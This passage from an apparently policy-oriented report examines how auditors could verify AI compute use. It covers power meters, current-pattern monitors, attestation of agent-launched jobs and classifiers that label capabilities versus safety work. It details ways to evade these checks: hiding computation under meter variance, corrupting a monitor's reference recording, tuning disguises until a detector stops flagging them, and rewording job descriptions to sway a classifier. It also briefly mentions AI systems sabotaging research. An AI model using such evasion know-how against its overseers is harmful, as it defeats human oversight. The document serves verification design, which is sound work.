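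The auditor can also use timed questions without erasing anything. If the developer says that a chip is running a certain model, the auditor can ask for random pieces of the model's weights. A chip that holds another model wouldn't have time to fetch them. This shows only what was in memory at that moment.

### What can an electricity meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might reveal work that the developer left out of its record. A meter on the power supply has the advantage that its readings don't pass through the developer's chips or software.

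The same operation doesn't always use the same amount of energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a developer could hide because of this variation. They took measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and assumed that nobody can falsify the meter reading and that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format.

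The ratio is the most hidden computation consistent with the meter reading, divided by the amount the chip could do in the same time if it worked nonstop in the declared format. In the worst case the ratio is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work could use less precise numbers, which a chip processes faster. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

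The worst case occurs when declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. Depending on the data, each of these operations uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work may draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. The auditor has to accept the high figure as honest. If the work really draws the low one, 143 watts are left over. The power that the chip uses for everything except computing can vary by another 41 watts. The cheapest hidden operation costs only 0.51 picojoules, which gives

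(143 + 41) watts ÷ 0.51 picojoules ≈ 361 trillion hidden operations a second

This is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. If the chip does the hidden work with 8-bit numbers, that work also fits into the 58% of the time that the declared work leaves free. Less declared work would use less energy that could conceal the hidden work, while more would leave less time to run it.

The calculation assumes the developer has every advantage at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a cheating run that drew the same total energy as an honest one. The cheating run hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, nearly twice as much as it declared. The true worst case for an auditor with only the meter and the declared format is between 0.41 and 1.16.

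More information brings the limit down. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| Meter reading and declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from a rerun | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model layers that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was already in use throughout | 0.059 |

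The rerun helps only if the auditor also knows the chip's clock speed during the original job, since a chip uses more energy per operation at higher speeds. Nobody has a method ready for measuring that speed independently. Without one, the limit stays at about 1 even after a rerun. The third row assumes that hidden work will be useful and won't use unusually little energy, which may be reasonable, but the auditor can't check it.

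Even the best figure, 5.9%, is about six times the share in Gloria Z's example. If it applied to that data centre, the developer could reach 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 20 days. The limit for a whole data centre may well be looser, because Kimpson and colleagues tested chips one at a time, using the chips' own energy counters. A meter on the building's supply would also include cooling and power-conversion losses, which add uncertainty. The developer could also choose how to spread its declared work across thousands of chips.

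### Recognising hidden training from the current

The current a chip draws also rises and falls differently when it is training a model than when it is answering customers, because training repeats the same steps over and over. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used these patterns to look for hidden training.

In two earlier studies that Kimpson describes, researchers trained software on labelled examples of training and other work. The software identified training correctly 97% and 98% of the time, but in one study detection fell to 43% against one disguise it hadn't learned. Kimpson instead taught a program only what the declared work looked like and had it flag everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

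Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was idling and inference with a small language model of 168 million weights. Any training counted as prohibited, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. A program examined the recording in five-second periods and flagged at least 99.9% of those that contained training.

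Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of the last five overlapping periods looked wrong. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training between stretches of declared inference, the shortest about five seconds long. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor depends on the reference recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out an honest activity, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip idled. A corrupt recording is more dangerous, because if the developer secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording, the monitor learns to accept training. In one test, training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, yet the monitor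 missed the hardest-to-detect hidden run entirely and raised no alarms on honest work.

The auditor therefore has to control what runs while she records. She can also test the monitor later by running some training herself and checking that the alarm goes off, but this doesn't always work. In the test with 5% training, the monitor still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time but missed the disguised run. She should also record on several days, because in a rough check, references made from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days.

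### Which result should an auditor rely on?

The two studies address different questions, which is why they seem to disagree about how much electrical measurements can show. The meter study uses only total energy to estimate how much work a developer could hide if it chose everything to its own advantage. The current study ignores the total and uses the pattern, which can show that something undeclared ran, but not how much. A run that matched the energy of an honest one might still be detectable from its pattern, but nobody has tested this.

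The disguises in the current study were fixed in advance, but a determined developer could keep adjusting its software until the detector stopped flagging it. The 99.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to what such a developer could hide. I expect it to hold up better against a company that cuts corners than against a state that can practise on chips in its own laboratory.

The test also used an unusually simple list of permitted work, suited to a data centre where the rules allow no training. Most developers also train models legitimately, and including that training in the recording would make hidden training look much more normal. The recording has to include every declared activity, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works when there are hundreds.

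False alarms could also become a problem. If each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm in 8.8 hours, less than half an hour of which was inference. An alarm also means only that the work didn't match the declaration. In the test, ordinary non-AI calculations kept the monitor in alarm almost constantly.

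The methods work better together. A rerun tightens the energy limit, and the network record establishes which job the auditor should rerun. Checking the pattern of the electric current makes it harder to disguise hidden work as declared work that takes little compute. But they all apply only to chips the auditor has found.

### What has anyone built?

Few people work on this hardware. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers. One company involved, Amodo Design, provided the H200 and current sensors for Kimpson's experiment. According to the system overview, the company has also run first tests of memory wiping and compared kinds of network tap.

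| Method | Most advanced test described | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing all traffic | Software simulation at 39 megabits a second | A physical gateway |
| Limiting unexplained output | None; the proposal sketches a plan for a prototype | The complete procedure |
| Wiping memory | Amodo's early experiments | Telling servers' memories apart by timing over a network |
| Measuring total energy | Individual A100s, with their own counters | External meters and whole data centres |
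| Recognising current patterns | One H200 with a small model | Several chips on one sensor, large models and developers that adapt |

Parts of the gateway exist in other products. For example, researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya and colleagues report that such switches have already reached 100 gigabits a second, which is about 2,500 times the speed of the simulation and is often the speed of a single link at the edge of a data centre. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. The demonstration would need only one AI server, the gateway and a second server to check the results.

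It is still unclear whether a passive splitter on the links inside a data centre leaves enough light for the receivers at the speeds that AI clusters use. Amodo is investigating this. If the splitter leaves too little light, auditors may have to rely on taps at the edge of the data centre, which give only indirect evidence of what the chips did.

No one has tested any of these methods at data-centre scale. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a writer who claims no expertise, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

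## Can attestation show what the compute was for, and how much of the work AI agents did?

An auditor who knew about every job on every chip would still have to find out what the jobs were for. Hardware can record that a certain program ran on 256 chips for 16 hours, that a model with a certain hash produced an answer, or that a certain key signed the order to start, but not that the job was safety research or that an AI agent was in charge of it. Those are descriptions, and two honest people can disagree about how to describe the same job. Claim E, about shares of compute and research, consists largely of such descriptions, as does claim B when the limit applies to a category of work.

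### Which work counts as capabilities R&D?

Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes AI at all more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as no company can make large capability gains with its exempt internal compute.

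*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a more detailed definition, intended to meet three conditions. Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities has to slow AI progress substantially. This must remain true when companies rearrange or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

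The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield exempt some work because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found these too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both and counting that work as capabilities.

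They would much rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than exempt one that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. They stress that the definition can't reliably identify which projects will improve capabilities, so an auditor who confirms a label confirms only that the company applied the rule correctly.

Some work is hard to classify. If a team trains a model to admit when it doesn't know something, the model becomes both more honest and more useful, so all of that compute counts under Dean and Larsen's wording. Faster software for serving customers also speeds up reinforcement learning. A set of hacking exercises can measure a dangerous skill or teach it. Dean and Larsen's sample log contains an R&D job of 12,400 GPU-hours that used files called "evals.py" and "rl-envs-v2". The names suggest a test and reinforcement learning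 tasks, respectively, so the entry alone doesn't show which it was.

Erring towards false positives would classify most of these cases as capabilities work. That would make the rule harder to evade, but under a tight cap, a company would have to give up some other capabilities work to train its model to be more honest.

### How would a company sort its jobs?

Dean and Larsen propose that AI and people share the sorting. For the 41,000 jobs a month in the earlier example, the obvious arrangement is for an AI classifier to read every entry and for people to review the largest jobs and any the classifier flags as doubtful. The public would see only the sampled project descriptions.

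A description reflects what its writer knew or chose to include. "We tested whether the model cheats on programming tasks" may be true even if another team used the same tasks for training a week later. The log's hashes of each job's code and data can help detect such reuse. If files from an exempt job appear in a capabilities run, the company could move the earlier job's hours into the capabilities total. But changing one byte gives a file a new hash, so the auditor would need a program that compares the files' contents, perhaps inside an enclave.

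### Separate keys for people and agents

To record who started a job, a developer could give each engineer a small device that signs only when someone touches it. Each agent would get its own signing key, which an enclave creates when the agent starts. The enclave's report would contain the hashes of the agent's program and model, so the auditor would know which software the key belonged to. The scheduler would refuse any job without a valid signature.

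Signatures could also make it harder to falsify the log's record of which agent started each job. Each request would include the hash of the request that led to it, and the agent would sign both. To later attribute an agent's job to a person, the developer would have to forge the agent's signature or leave the whole chain of requests out of the log.

An enclave that runs a model can also count the tokens the model reads and writes. In the sample log, one internal key accounts for 6.2 million tokens on a model called "m6-preview". An auditor could learn from an attested count how heavily the company used that model, without seeing any of the text.

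This kind of evidence could help enforce a rule proposed by the AI Futures Project, which would let companies automate AI R&D only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The rule would slow progress and delay the point at which AI systems are capable of sabotaging the research or training the next model to share their aims. The program that launches training runs could check the hash of the agent's model against a list of permitted ones. If the auditor received a commitment to a model's final weights nine months ago, the model must have existed by then. Further training changes the hash, so a newer version wouldn't match.

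But an old model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Ansari points out that developers can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools and memory, and that letting a model think longer or try repeatedly also improves its results. The rule would therefore have to cover the agent's program and token use as well as the age of its model.

The newest model could also contribute without launching a job. An engineer might ask it which experiment to run and type the answer into an older agent. Lifland worries that a company could do research with the models it offers to the public and bring the results back inside, or use another company's models. In all these cases, a permitted key would have launched the job. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for governing deployed models and judged none of them adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

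### From an instruction to a training run

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out whether a different mix of training data would make a model deceive its users less often. The agent plans the project and starts a second agent, which chooses the data, writes the code and submits a training job. The engineer approves the job, which runs on 256 GPUs for 16 hours, or 4,096 GPU-hours.

In the table, "attested" means that an enclave signed the evidence, "logged" means that the developer's ordinary systems recorded it, and "asserted" means that the auditor has no evidence beyond someone's statement.

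| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer wants to reduce deception | Project description | Asserted |
| The engineer instructs agent 1 | Signature from the engineer's device on a hash of the instruction | Logged |
| Agent 1 uses an approved model | Enclave report with hashes of the model and the agent's program | Attested |
| Agent 1 starts agent 2 | Request signed by agent 1's key, with a count of 5 million tokens | Attested |
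| Agent 2 takes an idea from another team's notes | File server's access record | Logged |
| Agent 2 submits the training job | Hashes of code and data signed by agent 2's key, with a count of 12 million tokens | Attested |
| The engineer approves the job | Signature from the engineer's device, 40 seconds after the request | Logged |
| The job trains the model | Signed GPU-hours and hashes of the starting and finished weights | Attested |
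| The job was safety research | Label in the log | Asserted |

The engineer's signatures count as logged rather than attested, because the company issues the devices and decides whose name goes with each one. A signature proves that somebody used the device, but not that they read the request. The attested links all depend on running the agents and the training in enclaves. Without enclaves, the developer's own software would write those entries, and they would be merely logged too.

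Even with a complete chain, the auditor can't tell how much of the work the agents did. If the agents' model has 100 billion weights, their 17 million tokens took about 2.4 GPU-hours by the rule of thumb given earlier, less than a thousandth of the compute in the training run. The share of "compute used by AI agents" is close to zero if the term means only the agents' own inference, but close to 100% if it includes jobs that agents launched. The company could honestly report either figure, so a rule would have to specify which one to report.

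The 40-second approval causes a similar problem. The engineer chose the goal and could stop the job, but the agents made nearly all the other choices. A company that wanted to report less AI-led work could require a person to approve every job and then count the approved jobs as led by people. The auditor could check how long people take to approve requests and how often they refuse, but a low refusal rate might just mean the agents are good at their work.

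### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, AI "collaborates" when it works with people and "leads" when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. People could easily disagree about whether AI led the data-mix job by that standard.

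Anthropic also calculated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% is a share of compute, while the 26% is a share of work and covers a different period. If Claude mostly leads small jobs, its share of the work will be larger than its share of the compute.

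The 26% figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. They can rate far more work than people could, but they may share blind spots with the agents whose work they rate. If Anthropic switched to a newer rating model between February and August, that could also account for some of the increase. I very much doubt this would explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could matter a good deal for a smaller change, such as from 26% to 30%.

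Attestation could remove some of these doubts. An enclave could sign a statement that one fixed model, with fixed instructions, rated every item in a committed set of work records and classed 26% of them as led by AI. The auditor would then know that nobody had dropped inconvenient items from the set or adjusted the ratings afterwards. She would still have to trust the model's ratings or have people check them. If people rated 400 randomly chosen items, sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way. Disagreement between the human raters could easily add more error. Ansari had a second person rate seven of his mechanisms on a written four-point readiness scale, and the two agreed on only five.

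Better definitions would help. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the American government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. People could probably agree more easily on whether an agent wrote the code for an experiment than on whether it led the project. But someone would still have to decide how much each task counts towards the total. Weighting tasks by time could undercount the choice of a research direction, which may take only ten minutes.

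Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who could read the underlying work. No signature can replace that reading. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

### A classifier inside an enclave

Many developers won't want an outsider to read all their research code. The developer and the auditor could have an AI read it instead, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and run that AI inside an enclave. They would agree on a classifier, its instructions and the category definitions, and the enclave's measurement would cover all of these. The enclave would load each job's code, settings and transcripts, check them against the hashes in the signed log, and run the classifier to label the job.

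Releasing only the total GPU-hours in each category would be safer than releasing a label for every job, because rivals could tell from a list of labels and hours when a big run began. Classifying the jobs would cost little. If each of 41,000 jobs came with 50,000 tokens of material, a classifier with 100 billion weights would need about 285 GPU-hours, or $570 at $2 per GPU-hour.

This would show whether the company applied one rule to every job in the log and whether anyone changed the labels afterwards. Several companies could use the same classifier, which would make their reports easier to compare. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, and companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Such corrections are harder here, because a company that disputes a label may have to show a person the code that the enclave was protecting.

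The classifier will also make mistakes, and their effect depends on how the company divides its compute. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of capabilities work and, because the two sides prefer false positives, wrongly counts 10% of everything else as capabilities work. If a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities R&D, the reported share would also be 66%, because the errors cancel out. If the company cut its true share to 15%, the reported share would be 23%. To bring the reported share down to 15%, it would have to cut the true share to about 6%.

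An auditor could estimate the classifier's error rates by having people review a sample of jobs, and then correct for them. She would have to repeat the review because the developer can adapt. It could rewrite a project description until the classifier accepts it as safety work, or add code comments meant to influence the label. If the auditor kept the classifier's weights secret, the developer would find it harder to test such changes in advance, but it would have to accept a classifier it couldn't inspect. The auditor could also recheck old jobs with a newer classifier, as in the network-record proposal described earlier.

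Even a perfect classifier couldn't track an idea from one project to another. Suppose a safety team spends 3,000 GPU-hours studying where a model learned to deceive, and also discovers that a fifth of the training data is useless. The next training run, which would have taken 4.2 million GPU-hours, now takes 840,000 fewer. The safety label was correct, and no file passed between the two jobs. Westover and Sheffield can reasonably ignore small projects when they add up compute, but a project's size is a poor guide to the value of its findings.

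*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to worry about such overlap. Its economic model divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Committing to one of the fixed divisions that Gan tested before knowing how well safety research works had only a small downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

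Lifland raises a related concern about rules that delay training runs but don't restrict other research. Better methods would accumulate unused, and somebody could steal them before the company was allowed to train again and apply them all at once.

### Could a rule do without the labels?

One response to these problems is to limit a company's total internal compute and let the company decide how to use it, so that nobody has to judge whether a project was really about safety. This is close to the simplest definition that Westover and Sheffield considered. The AI Futures Project's minimum of 70% for outside customers works the same way, because it leaves at most 30% for everything else.

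The drawback is that safety work has to compete with capabilities research for the same compute. If a company used the whole 30% for R&D and put 6% of that toward safety, the share Anthropic did in that week of July, safety would get 1.8% of its total compute. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a slowed-down company uses 20% of its compute for capabilities and another 22% for misuse monitoring and other R&D. A cap without labels would have to be 42% to leave room for all of this, but the company could then use the entire 42% for capabilities. If the cap were 20%, capabilities, monitoring and safety research would have to share that 20%.

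In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A rule requiring such a shift can't be enforced unless verifiers can tell safety research from capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project's solution is to reserve perhaps 25% of compute for safety research and make companies publish all the code and results from it, with limited exceptions. Companies would have little reason to use that compute for capabilities, since their rivals would benefit too, and outsiders could spot flagrant violations. Together with the 70% for customers, this would leave 5% for everything else. But publishing some safety research, such as a study of how models evade monitoring, could be dangerous, so somebody would have to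 decide which studies to exempt, and that brings back some of the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

Even a total cap requires the auditor to distinguish internal work from external work. A company could exploit that distinction through the scheme described earlier, in which it has an outside firm generate its training data. A percentage cap also allows more internal compute as a company adds chips. A company that tripled its chips under a 30% cap would have nearly as much internal compute as it had in total before. The AI Futures Project would therefore measure what the models can do and adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

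Limits could also apply directly to the models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

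A limit on loss would be much easier to attest than a limit on capabilities R&D, because nobody would have to establish what each job was for. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can already show how well a committed model predicts texts the auditor chooses, at least for smaller models. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to such a limit, which other measures would have to offset. Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much AI research they can do. A developer could also submit a weaker model for the test and leave a better one out of its record.
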